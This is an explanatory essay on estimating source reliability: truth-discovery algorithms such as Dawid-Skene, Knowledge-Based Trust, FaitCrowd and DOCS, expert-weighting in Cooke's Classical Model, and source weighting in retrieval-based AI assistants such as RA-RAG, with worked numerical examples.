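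Suppose three websites, A, B and C, each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions. All three agree on ten of them. A disagrees with the other two on two questions, B on three and C on five. In a simple version of the method, each site has a single accuracy rate:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as true. A is then right on 18 of 20 (90%), B on 17 (85%) and C on 15 (75%).
2. Use these scores to work out how likely each answer is to be true. Suppose A says yes and the others say no. If the truth is yes, A is right and the others are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.034. If the truth is no, the probability of these answers is 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.064. A's answer therefore has a 35% chance of being true.
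3. Give each site a new score, the average probability that its answers are true. A now gets 89%, B 82% and C 70%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

B's and C's scores fall more than A's, so the method gradually gives A's answers more weight. In the sixth round, the chance that A is right when it disagrees with both B and C passes 50%, and it eventually settles at 64%. The final scores are 93% for A, 79% for B and 67% for C. On two questions, the method ends up preferring A's answer to the one shared by the two less reliable sites.

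Dawid and Skene's full method replaces the accuracy rate with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a source gives each answer for each possible true answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues' survey, a worker says no to 20% of the questions whose answer is yes, and yes to 30% of those whose answer is no, a difference that a single accuracy rate would not show. The full method also estimates how often each answer is true.

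The 20 questions can't rule out the opposite case, in which every majority answer is false and all three sites are usually wrong. The method avoids this conclusion only by starting from the majority answers, so it relies on most sources being better than chance. Zheng and colleagues compared the 17 methods on five datasets and found that none consistently beat the others.

Copying does more damage. Suppose a fourth site, D, copies all its answers from C, the worst of the three. The five questions on which C stood alone are now ties, with two sites on each side. If a tie counts as half right, C's starting score rises from 75% to 87.5% and A's falls from 90% to 77.5%. After two more rounds, C and D score above 99% because they always agree with each other, while A scores 65%. Sources can also share errors without copying one another, for example when two newspapers use the same news agency.

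### Scoring the web

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied this approach to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. A fact might be that Barack Obama's nationality is American. By default, each source starts with an accuracy of 80%. The algorithm uses the sources' accuracies to estimate the probability that each fact is true, then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeats both steps.

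These questions have many possible wrong answers, which makes agreement stronger evidence. The model assumes that a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and otherwise picks one of n wrong values at random. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is 80% accurate multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With ten possible wrong values, it multiplies the odds of its answer against any particular rival by 0.8 / 0.02 = 40. Two websites seldom invent the same wrong birthday independently, but they may well copy it, and then the model gives their agreement far too much weight. Dong and colleagues say that detecting copies among billions of web sources was still an open problem.

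They did deal with another kind of error, in which the software misreads a page. In one of their examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs, some of them inaccurate, produce twelve readings for each nationality, so counting readings would give a tie. The new model estimates the accuracy of the programs as well as the pages, so it can attribute most of the Kenyan readings to inaccurate programs rather than to errors on good pages.

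The scores did fairly well in a manual check. Dong and colleagues sampled 100 sites that had scored above 90%, looked at ten facts from each, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance, which runs from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.

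Two of the 100 sites failed the check because the extracted facts weren't about the site's own subject. For instance, a directory of South American businesses might get a high score for correctly stating each city's country, but that is no evidence that its business listings are right. Dong and colleagues suggested identifying each site's main topics and ignoring facts about anything else.

### Learning reliability for each topic

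*FaitCrowd* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2015) went further and gave each source a separate level of expertise on each topic. Its algorithm infers the topics by grouping questions according to their wording and which sources answer them correctly. At the same time, it estimates the true answers and each source's expertise, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

Ma and colleagues tested FaitCrowd on two datasets. One came from a phone app based on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, in which 37,029 people gave 214,849 answers to 2,103 questions. In the other, 18 computer systems answered 328 questions about people and organisations. They also ran the rival methods on all the questions together and then on each topic separately. This makes the study one of the few direct comparisons of overall scores, separate topic scores and a method that learns everything jointly. The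 table shows error rates for some of the methods, as the percentage of questions each got wrong. ZenCrowd, CRH and CATD give each source one overall score.

| Method | Quiz, all together | Quiz, topic by topic | Systems, all together | Systems, topic by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.80 | 10.13 | 11.28 | 11.44 |
| Dawid and Skene | 9.75 | 10.12 | 10.98 | 11.53 |
| ZenCrowd | 8.99 | 9.88 | 15.55 | 12.83 |
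| CRH | 8.66 | 8.56 | 8.54 | 7.62 |
| CATD | 4.85 | 5.04 | not tested | not tested |
| FaitCrowd (joint) | 3.99 | – | 6.10 | – |

On the quiz, splitting by topic made eight of the nine rival methods worse, and the error of one, called Investment, rose from 11.5% to 24.8%. On the other dataset, four of eight methods improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. This is roughly what you would expect from the rule about sample sizes. The average quiz player gave about six answers across twelve topics, or half an answer per topic. The average computer system gave about 18 answers on each of eight topics, which is close to the point where separate scores start to help. Some of these differences are probably noise, though. A majority vote doesn't use reliability scores, so splitting the questions shouldn't affect it much, yet its error on the quiz rose by a third of a percentage point.

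FaitCrowd had the lowest error on both datasets, but its lead over the best rival was small. It got about 84 quiz questions wrong, compared with 102 for CATD. On the second dataset it got 20 wrong and the best rival got 23, but that difference could easily be luck. FaitCrowd also did best on hard questions, missing 5 of the 44 at the hardest level, while every rival missed at least 9. In one case, 25 people chose answer A, 12 B, 4 C and 7 D, and FaitCrowd correctly picked D because the people who chose it had more expertise on the topic.

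It's harder to tell how much of this came from separating the topics. CATD ignores topics but accounts for how few answers each person has given, and that was enough to halve the error of a majority vote. When Ma and colleagues removed question difficulty from FaitCrowd, its error on the quiz rose from 3.99% to 4.47%, more than halfway back to CATD's. So on this dataset, handling short records sensibly probably mattered more than separating the topics. FaitCrowd also leaves out carry-over between topics. It has a prior for expertise but draws each person's expertise on each topic independently, so an excellent record on history doesn't raise someone's expected score on geography.

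*DOCS* (Zheng, Li and Cheng, 2016) sorts questions into 26 fixed topics, such as sports and politics, instead of letting an algorithm find the topics. It uses a database to look up the people and things that a question mentions. This lets it distinguish a question comparing the heights of two basketball players from one comparing the heights of two mountains, which methods based on wording tend to group together. A question can also belong partly to several topics. DOCS treats the question of whether Michael Jordan won more basketball championships than Kobe Bryant as 78% sports and 22% films, because Jordan also starred in a film.

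Suppose one worker answers yes to that question and two answer no. The first is 90% accurate on sports, and the others are 60% and 30% accurate. If the question is purely about sports, the probability that yes is correct is 93%. On films, the same workers are 60%, 30% and 90% accurate, so if the question is purely about films, the probability is 28%. Weighting these probabilities by 0.78 for sports and 0.22 for films gives 79%, so DOCS answers yes, which is correct. The calculation assumes that the question belongs to one topic and that only the choice of topic is uncertain. It therefore can't represent a question that requires knowledge of two topics, like the earlier one about a patent case and a bankruptcy.

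On four datasets, DOCS was more accurate than FaitCrowd and the other methods its designers tested, even when they gave two topic-aware methods the true topic of each question. Its estimates of a worker's quality became consistently good once the worker had answered about 80 questions, or about 20 per topic in the two datasets with only four topics. Like Dawid and Skene's method, DOCS assumes that workers answer independently.

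Later methods extend the idea to questions with more than one true answer, such as who wrote a book with two authors. *Domain-Aware Multi-Truth Discovery from Conflicting Sources* (Lin and Chen, 2018) lets a source be more reliable on, say, horror books than on history books. *Enhancing domain-aware multi-truth data fusion* (Azzalini, Piantella and colleagues, 2022) adds a measure of each source's authority that uses evidence of copying. This is sensible because copying can be common on one topic and rare on another, in which case it distorts only some of a source's scores.

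### How finely to divide topics

Dividing a topic such as medicine into subtopics reflects differences in a source's reliability more closely, but leaves fewer claims in each. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), giving a source several reliability scores makes more sense as the number of observations becomes very large. The rule about sample sizes also applies to subtopics. If a source is about 70% reliable on medicine and its reliability on medical subtopics differs by only 3 points, each subtopic would need more than 230 checked claims for a separate score to be worthwhile.

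Dong and colleagues divide a website more or less finely depending on how much data it provides. Their smallest unit is one kind of fact on one page, such as dates of birth. If a unit has fewer than five facts, the program merges it with similar facts from the same website and, if that still isn't enough, with the rest of the site. Merging is often needed, because 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five facts. When the program started with default accuracies, merging cut the average squared error of its estimates from 0.105 to 0.090. Finer divisions can be usable when some answers are already known. When the program started with accuracies based on known facts from a database, merging raised the error slightly, from 0.054 to 0.059, although it also raised the share of facts the program could evaluate from 86% to 96%.

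A minimum of five is low. By the rough rule, it suits sources that are 80% accurate and whose parts differ by about 18 points. But raising the minimum made little difference in the tests, and lowering it to two increased the calibration error by 29%.

Under merging, a unit with five facts keeps its own score but a unit with four loses it. Partial pooling avoids this abrupt cutoff by shrinking each subtopic's estimate toward that of its parent topic. The website from the first section was right on 95% of its claims overall but on only one of three about tax law. With a prior weight of ten, pooling tax law directly with the overall score gives (9.5 + 1) / 13, or 81%. If the site was also right on 14 of 20 claims about other areas of law, its estimate for law is (9.5 + 14) / 30, or 78%, and shrinking tax law toward that gives 68%. This estimate is 13 points lower because the site seems to be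 less reliable on law in general.

The best way to divide a source's claims is by whatever causes its errors, which may not be the topic. Wikipedia's editors, for example, divide Rolling Stone's articles partly by date and type of writer. But if you draw the boundaries after looking at the errors, you can make almost any source look bad at something, so it's better to choose the boundaries first or test them on new claims.

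### New topics

When a source starts writing about a new topic, it has no score for that topic, so the pooled estimate is the prior. That may be good enough for deciding whether to believe the next claim. If the source is also new, the prior has to come from other sources like it. DOCS tests new workers on 20 questions with known answers, chosen to cover the topics in roughly the proportions in which they come up. Its accuracy improved a lot with the first few test questions and levelled off at around 20.

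A good record on a related topic helps only modestly unless the two topics are highly correlated. In the normal model, perfect knowledge of a source's reliability on one topic reduces the variance on another by the fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, which shrinks a standard deviation of 10 points to 8.7. For the source that is right 70% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points across topics, checking seven claims on the new topic would reduce the variance by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.9, perfect knowledge of the old topic would be as informative as checking about 90 claims on the new one.

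## What expert elicitation shows about which test questions to use

DOCS tests new workers on questions from the topics they will be working on. Experts often can't be tested this way. A government asks glaciologists how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level because nobody knows the answer, and it may stay unknown for decades. The government can only test them on other questions, and someone has to decide how similar those should be to the real one. Expert elicitation, the formal collection of experts' judgments for use as data, therefore provides some evidence on how well accuracy on one topic predicts accuracy on another.

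### The Classical Model

The best-known method for testing experts is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how it works:

1. Each expert answers every question with three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. Some are target questions, which matter for the decision, and the rest are seed questions, whose answers the tester knows or will soon learn.
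2. Her three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. The tester counts how many of the true answers to the seed questions fall into each. If she is well calibrated, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The tester turns these counts into a score for statistical accuracy.
4. The tester also scores her informativeness, which is higher when her ranges are narrow.
5. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy score is below a cut-off.
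6. For each target question, the tester averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

If M is the number of seed questions and s1 to s4 are the shares of true answers in the four intervals, the accuracy score starts from

D = 2M × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)]

The part in brackets is the relative entropy between the expert's shares and the ideal ones. It is zero if they match exactly and grows as they differ more. The accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, according to a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better.

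Suppose the counts for ten seed questions are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Each outer interval contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and each inner one contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four terms add up to 0.044. D is 20 times that, or 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. This is the best possible score with ten questions, because a perfect match would need four and a half answers in each inner interval. Now suppose the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3, so that seven of the ten true answers fall outside ranges that should have missed about one. The four terms are then 0.832, −0.150, −0.162 and 0.538, which makes D 21.1 and the score about 0.0001.

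| True answers in the four intervals | D | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 7.95 | 0.047 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 13.86 | 0.003 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 21.13 | 0.0001 |

The fifth row comes from Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The ranges given by the expert in that row contained the expected nine of the ten true answers, but her middle estimate was too high every time.

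A score based on only ten questions is noisy. The experts in the third and fourth rows both missed four answers, but only one passes the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above that cut-off. In one of their examples, an expert scores 0.39 instead of 0.83 because four of her middle estimates are exactly right, and the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower half of the range.

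An expert who knows nothing about a subject can still get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. This score also uses relative entropy, but to measure how far the expert's distribution is from an even spread over the plausible values. On a question about a percentage, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 gets an informativeness score of about 1.2, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55.

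Suppose two experts have those average informativeness scores, and their accuracy scores are 0.31 and 0.83. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.37 and 0.46, so the first expert gets 45% of the weight and the second gets 55%. A third expert with an accuracy score of 0.0001 would get less than a thousandth of the weight even if her informativeness score were 3. Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, so informativeness matters mainly between experts who are both reasonably accurate.

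In the usual version of the model, the tester tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted combination the best score on the seed questions. This can eliminate most of the panel. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts in which nearly all the weight went to one or two.

### Weights that vary by question

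The model can also weight an expert differently on each question. Under these "item weights", her accuracy score is the same for every question, but her informativeness is measured separately on each one. If she widens her range on a question she knows little about, her weight on it falls. This is a kind of topic-specific trust that needs no separate record for each topic, because the expert shows where she knows less by giving wider ranges.

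Item weights do slightly better than fixed ones on the seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two across 33 studies. With item weights, the typical product of accuracy and informativeness was 3.9 times that of a simple average of the experts, compared with 3.4 times for fixed weights.

Item weights work badly when an expert doesn't know her limits. A volcanologist might be careful about eruptions but overconfident about what ash does to jet engines. Her ranges on engines would be too narrow, so item weights would give her more influence on the topic where she deserves less. Only seed questions about engines would reveal the problem. Asking experts to rate their own expertise may not help much, since in a study Hemming describes, these ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their estimates.

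### Choosing seed questions

A seed question can be about the same topic as the target or an adjacent one. It can also ask for a prediction or a retrodiction, meaning an estimate of something that has already happened but that the expert doesn't know. Hanea and Nane rank the combinations:

| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic as the target | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
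| Adjacent topic | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

If the target question is what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed question asks for a recent percentage that an official report will publish next month. Sometimes, though, the topic is too new to have any data. In one elicitation, the target question was how a parasite affects an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, so the testers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species.

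The line between "same" and "adjacent" can be fine. Hanea and Nane say that if the target is the number of salmonella cases in a whole country, questions about cases in its provinces may count as adjacent. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to adjacent topics. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that little is known about what makes a good seed question. The ranking is therefore sensible advice from practitioners, but experiments haven't established it.

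If the target questions need several kinds of expertise, Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seed questions or, if there is enough money, a separate panel for each specialty. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 for a typical one-day workshop. Split across three specialties, 15 questions give only five each, so partial pooling would be a natural fit.

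Making the seed questions as similar as possible to the target can also cause problems, because the accuracy score assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose all ten ask about flu cases in different provinces during the same winter. If the winter is unusually bad, all ten true answers may be above the expert's ranges, and she will look very overconfident because of one surprise. The simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* confirm that related questions lower the scores of well-calibrated experts, especially those who know less about the subject. The weights can still be useful if badly calibrated experts score clearly worse, but it is better to use varied questions on the right topic than nearly identical ones.

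### Do the weights work?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that less than a third of the experts in the 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Combining experts' judgments improves accuracy a lot. In an older, partly overlapping collection of studies, Hanea and Nane found that 73% of individual experts scored below 0.05 for accuracy, compared with about 7% of the combined distributions.

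Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, performance weights had the higher product of accuracy and informativeness in 32 of the 33 studies. This test favors performance weights, because the method chooses weights that do well on those questions.

They then set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and leave two for the test. Performance weights still had the higher product of accuracy and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. They scored higher because they were about twice as informative as equal weights. Their accuracy score was only 75% of the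 equal-weight score, even when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights.

Some of that extra informativeness comes from relying on fewer experts, whether or not they are better. Suppose one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 to a question about a percentage, and another answers 40, 50 and 60. Each has a 90% range 20 points wide, but if you average their distributions equally, the 90% range runs from about 6 to 59. You could cut it back to 20 points by choosing one expert with a coin toss, without learning who is better. Performance weights often come close to choosing one expert. In 12 of the 33 studies, item weights reproduced the best performer's answers.

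But Colson and Cooke also describe an analysis of older studies in which the true value was closer to the middle estimate of the performance-weighted combination 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The analysis covered 75 million predictions, but they came from splitting the same few dozen studies in different ways, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

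Earlier researchers had removed one seed question at a time and found a smaller advantage for performance weights, or none. Cooke objects that this test is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever got it wrong. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If you remove one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and you test it on the tail you removed. Leaving out two questions in ten doesn't entirely avoid this problem, so the out-of-sample results may slightly understate how well performance weights do.

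In all these tests, the questions for setting the weights and the questions for testing them came from the same set, which the testers had usually chosen to suit one panel and one problem. This limitation matters more here because the tests show how well a record predicts performance on similar questions, but not how well it predicts performance on a different topic.

### Irrelevant questions

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman came closest to testing this directly in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* (2021). They weighted experts by their performance on sets of seed questions that included many "irrelevant" ones, which most people would consider outside the topic of the target questions. They then compared this weighting with equal weighting on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights.

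Weights based on relevant questions did not differ appreciably from weights based on irrelevant ones. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of accuracy and informativeness, but not on accuracy alone. The experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different topics. A combination's performance on its own seed questions poorly predicted its later performance on irrelevant questions.

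Hemming and colleagues advise using equal weights if no relevant seed questions are available, although the small effect of question choice seems to suggest that any test questions will do. Whether their advice is right depends on why the choice made so little difference.

Experts' failure to adapt to very different topics is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing your limits is a general skill. If it were, experts who did well on one set of questions should also do well on the other, and irrelevant questions would measure the skill almost as well as relevant ones. Accuracy could still carry over to some extent, because the accuracy score requires only ranges of the right width, not knowledge, and someone who is honest with herself about medicine may be equally honest about football. Informativeness is less likely to carry over, because giving narrow ranges that are right takes knowledge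 of the topic.

Or the scores may be too noisy to show a difference. One unlucky answer can change an expert's accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.31, and Colson and Cooke note that removing a single seed question can change it by a factor of three or more. Weights based on such scores will be erratic whichever questions you use, and a modest advantage for relevant questions could easily disappear. Hemming and colleagues call for more research on the effect of question type, and Hanea and colleagues say that the field needs larger, repeatable experiments.

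A third possibility is that the choice of questions matters little because performance weights are hardly better than equal ones. In an earlier study, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the model to 58 people who had answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve a group's judgments but that nobody can guarantee it in advance. *A hypothesis test algorithm for determining when weighting individual judgments reliably improves* (2024) gives a general reason for this, that testers can only estimate the right weights.

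Some experts are better than others, at least on the kinds of questions in the 49 studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) analysed in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. To test whether the differences were only luck, they randomly shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel, so that each artificial expert was a mixture of real ones. The real experts differed from one another by much more than shuffling could explain.

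The second and third explanations together fit the results best. Performance weights increased the product of the scores without improving accuracy, roughly as you would expect if much of their benefit came from narrowing the panel to a few people. Almost any set of questions would narrow the panel. A better test of general skill would give the same experts perhaps 50 questions on each of two topics and measure the correlation between their scores on the two. The carry-over rule depends on that correlation, which comparing combinations of experts doesn't measure.

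Until someone measures it, the advice to fall back on equal weights seems right for very different topics. It may be too cautious for closely related ones, since someone who is badly overconfident about one oyster parasite is probably not the best person to ask about another.

### Overconfidence and forecasting skill

Psychologists have often found that people are too sure of their answers to general questions. For example, perhaps only 60% of the claims someone makes with 80% confidence are true. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* describes a study that found this pattern on certain questions, but distinguishes the pattern from the conclusion that people are more confident than they should be.

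The distinction matters for choosing seed questions because some questions are misleading. Rome is further north than New York, but many people would say the opposite with some confidence because New York's winters are colder. A sensible person will look overconfident on a list of such questions and may look too cautious on a list of straightforward ones. Comparing several people on the same questions partly solves this, because they all face the same tricks. But if one person seems overconfident about history and not about geography, the history questions may simply have been trickier.

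Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence that skill can extend across topics. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran four large tournaments on world events. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the topics included pandemics, changes of leadership, international negotiations and economic shifts. One team, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Colson and Cooke report that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's group selected a small number of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people by their results, and that the project won.

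Someone who understood only pandemics would have struggled to get a good overall score on such a mixture, which suggests that whatever made the best forecasters good was useful on more than one topic. But a forecaster could do very well overall by being brilliant on elections and ordinary on everything else. To tell the difference, you would need to rank the same people separately on each topic and compare the rankings. Because the questions were all about world affairs and all asked for the probability of an event that people could later check, the tournaments are better evidence about adjacent topics than about distant ones.

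Expert elicitation studies support testing people instead of trusting their reputations. Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts. A person's track record on an adjacent topic may therefore be a better guide than a professorship in the topic itself, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly in these studies.

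### Basketball and marbles

Skill with probabilities can fail to transfer even when the problem stays the same. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, studied writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN who made predictions about basketball playoff series, which are won by the first team to win four games. The experts gave a team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games and, separately, its chance of winning the series. The chances for the individual games imply a chance for the series, so the researchers could check whether an expert's predictions were consistent without waiting to see who won.

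The experts were fairly consistent. The chance an expert gave for the series typically differed by 5 percentage points from the chance implied by the individual games, compared with 10 points for readers of an ESPN blog.

Months later, the researchers gave experts the same problem with marbles instead of basketball games. The experts estimated the chance of drawing at least four black marbles when taking one from each of seven jars, each with 100 black and red marbles. For four of the five sets of jars, the proportions of black marbles matched the chances the same expert had earlier given for the games of a real series. The experts' answers about marbles were, on average, twice as inconsistent as their answers about basketball. Those who had been most consistent about basketball were only slightly more likely to be consistent about marbles.

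In the fifth set, every jar held 95 black marbles. Most of the experts put the chance of drawing at least four black marbles in seven draws at 95%. The actual chance is over 99.98%, because only four or more red draws would prevent it. The experts seem to have had a good feel for basketball series without understanding the mathematics behind them. They improved over the first four sets, so they were probably trying.

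The two tasks differed slightly. The experts chose the chances for the basketball games themselves but read the proportions of marbles off the page, and they may have thought that winning one game affects the next. Green and colleagues doubt that these differences explain the result, since the marble problem was if anything simpler. The experiment also measured whether people's probabilities were consistent with each other, not whether they were accurate. Marbles in jars are more abstract than any topic an expert is likely to meet at work, so a doctor answering questions about nutrition might lose less of her skill than the basketball experts did.

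Earlier studies of whether real-world skills carry over to the laboratory had mixed results. Professional footballers have to be unpredictable when they take penalties, and one group of researchers found that they were also good at being unpredictable in a card game. Another researcher analysed the same data and disagreed, and a separate study found that professionals did no better at the game than anyone else.

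These results suggest that a test should resemble the real task in form as well as in topic. Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating individual quantities tended to be worse at judging the relationships between those quantities.

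## How retrieval-based assistants weigh their sources

An AI assistant that answers from retrieved documents can take trust into account at four points. It can limit its search to certain sites. It can rank documents from better sources higher, so that those reach the language model. When documents disagree, it can give some sources more weight than others. And the model may favour some sources as it writes the answer, whether or not anyone intended it to.

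A typical retriever doesn't account for how trustworthy a source is. It converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages most similar to the question. A clinical guideline on vitamin C and a sales page for vitamin C tablets may match a question equally well. To favor the guideline, designers have to add some kind of weight, and recent designs differ mainly in what that weight measures.

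### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, designed a system called RA-RAG (Reliability-Aware RAG) that estimates how reliable each source is without anyone checking its claims by hand. It does this before users ask anything:

1. The designers generate test questions from the sources' documents. A document that blames 5G networks for COVID-19 gives the question "What causes COVID-19?"
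2. A language model answers each question several times, using one source's documents each time. If they contain nothing relevant, it should answer "I don't know".
3. A second program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weights.
5. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Its new weight is N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources.
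6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until the weights settle.

This method is similar to Dawid and Skene's, but simpler. Step 3 matters because a model given irrelevant documents often answers from memory, and a useless source then gets credit for what the model already knew. On one set of trivia questions, the model answered correctly 26% of the time when given irrelevant documents. The check reduced this to 4%.

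For each question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list, skipping any source with nothing relevant, until it has answers from four. It then combines those answers by weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, this took about nine calls to the model per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance gave an accuracy of 68.9%.

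RA-RAG gives each source one weight and uses it for every question. This is global trust, except that sources that don't answer a question are left out of the vote. Hwang and colleagues allow a source to be anything from a news site to a single politician. They didn't try splitting a newspaper into its health pages and sports pages, but a user of the method could enter these as two sources.

Most of their tests used simulated sources. For each question, they collected correct documents from Wikipedia and had a model write false ones that gave nine different wrong answers. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. In the harshest test, good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows the percentage of questions that a small model, Llama 3 8B, answered correctly on one dataset with nine sources.

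| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG | Vote using true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG performed almost as well as it would have with the true reliabilities, even when bad sources outnumbered good ones. The task was easier because each bad source gave one of the nine wrong answers at random, so their votes were split while the good sources agreed. Seven sites that all copied the same falsehood would be much harder to deal with.

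Each simulated source also had the same chance of being right on every question, regardless of topic. Separate weights for each topic could only have added noise, so these tests can't show whether such weights would help with real sources.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real claims, using Google News for the cross-checking. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had found 16.5% of one politician's claims true, and RA-RAG's estimate was 17.5%. For a second politician, the figures were 60.6% and 53.9%. For an account that posts breaking news on X, the researchers' own checks gave 73.8% and RA-RAG's estimate was 66.0%. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims, so the politicians' figures don't describe everything they say. Hwang and colleagues admit that the method is hard to use on specialised topics, because few other sources discuss them, and a source's overall record may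 be the worst guide on those same topics.

### When topic weights change the answer

Suppose an assistant finds three sources on whether two medicines are safe together. Source A says yes, and B and C say no. A is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% on medicine. B and C are each right 70% of the time overall and 80% on medicine. If the sources err independently, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

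| Reliability used | Weight for A | Weight for B and C together | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 | 2 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.69 | 62% |
| On medicine | ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 | 2 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 2.77 | 9% |

With global weights the assistant says that the medicines are safe together, and with medical weights it says that they aren't.

RA-RAG would choose the answer from B and C here, without using any information specific to medicine. Its formula gives A a weight of 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, and B and C 1.1 each, or 2.2 together. These weights make it hard for one good source to outvote two mediocre ones. That helps in this case, but it would lead to the wrong choice on a topic where A really is right 90% of the time.

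Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers, as with the web facts that Google scored. With two possible wrong answers instead of one, B and C would narrowly win, by 3.08 to 2.89, even if sources were weighted by overall reliability. Topic weights are therefore most likely to change the result on yes-or-no questions that only a few sources address.

Suppose the medical figures come from checking just five medical claims per source, of which three were true for A and four each for B and C. Partial pooling, with a prior that has the weight of ten claims, estimates medical accuracy at (9 + 3) / 15 = 80% for A and (7 + 4) / 15 = 73% for B and C. The weights are then 1.39 for A and 2.02 for B and C combined. Five checks per source are enough to reverse the decision, but the assistant should be only 65% confident in the new one, rather than 91%.

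The assistant also has to recognise that the question is medical. Some questions are hard to classify, such as whether an insurer must pay for a drug. In this example, a mistake would often do no harm because the medical figures favour B and C so strongly. If the overall figures apply to non-medical questions, B and C are more likely to be right whenever the question has more than about a 23% chance of being medical. An assistant that assigns each question to its most likely topic would fail to favour B and C when that chance was between 23% and 50%. DOCS would favour them because it splits a question between topics by probability.

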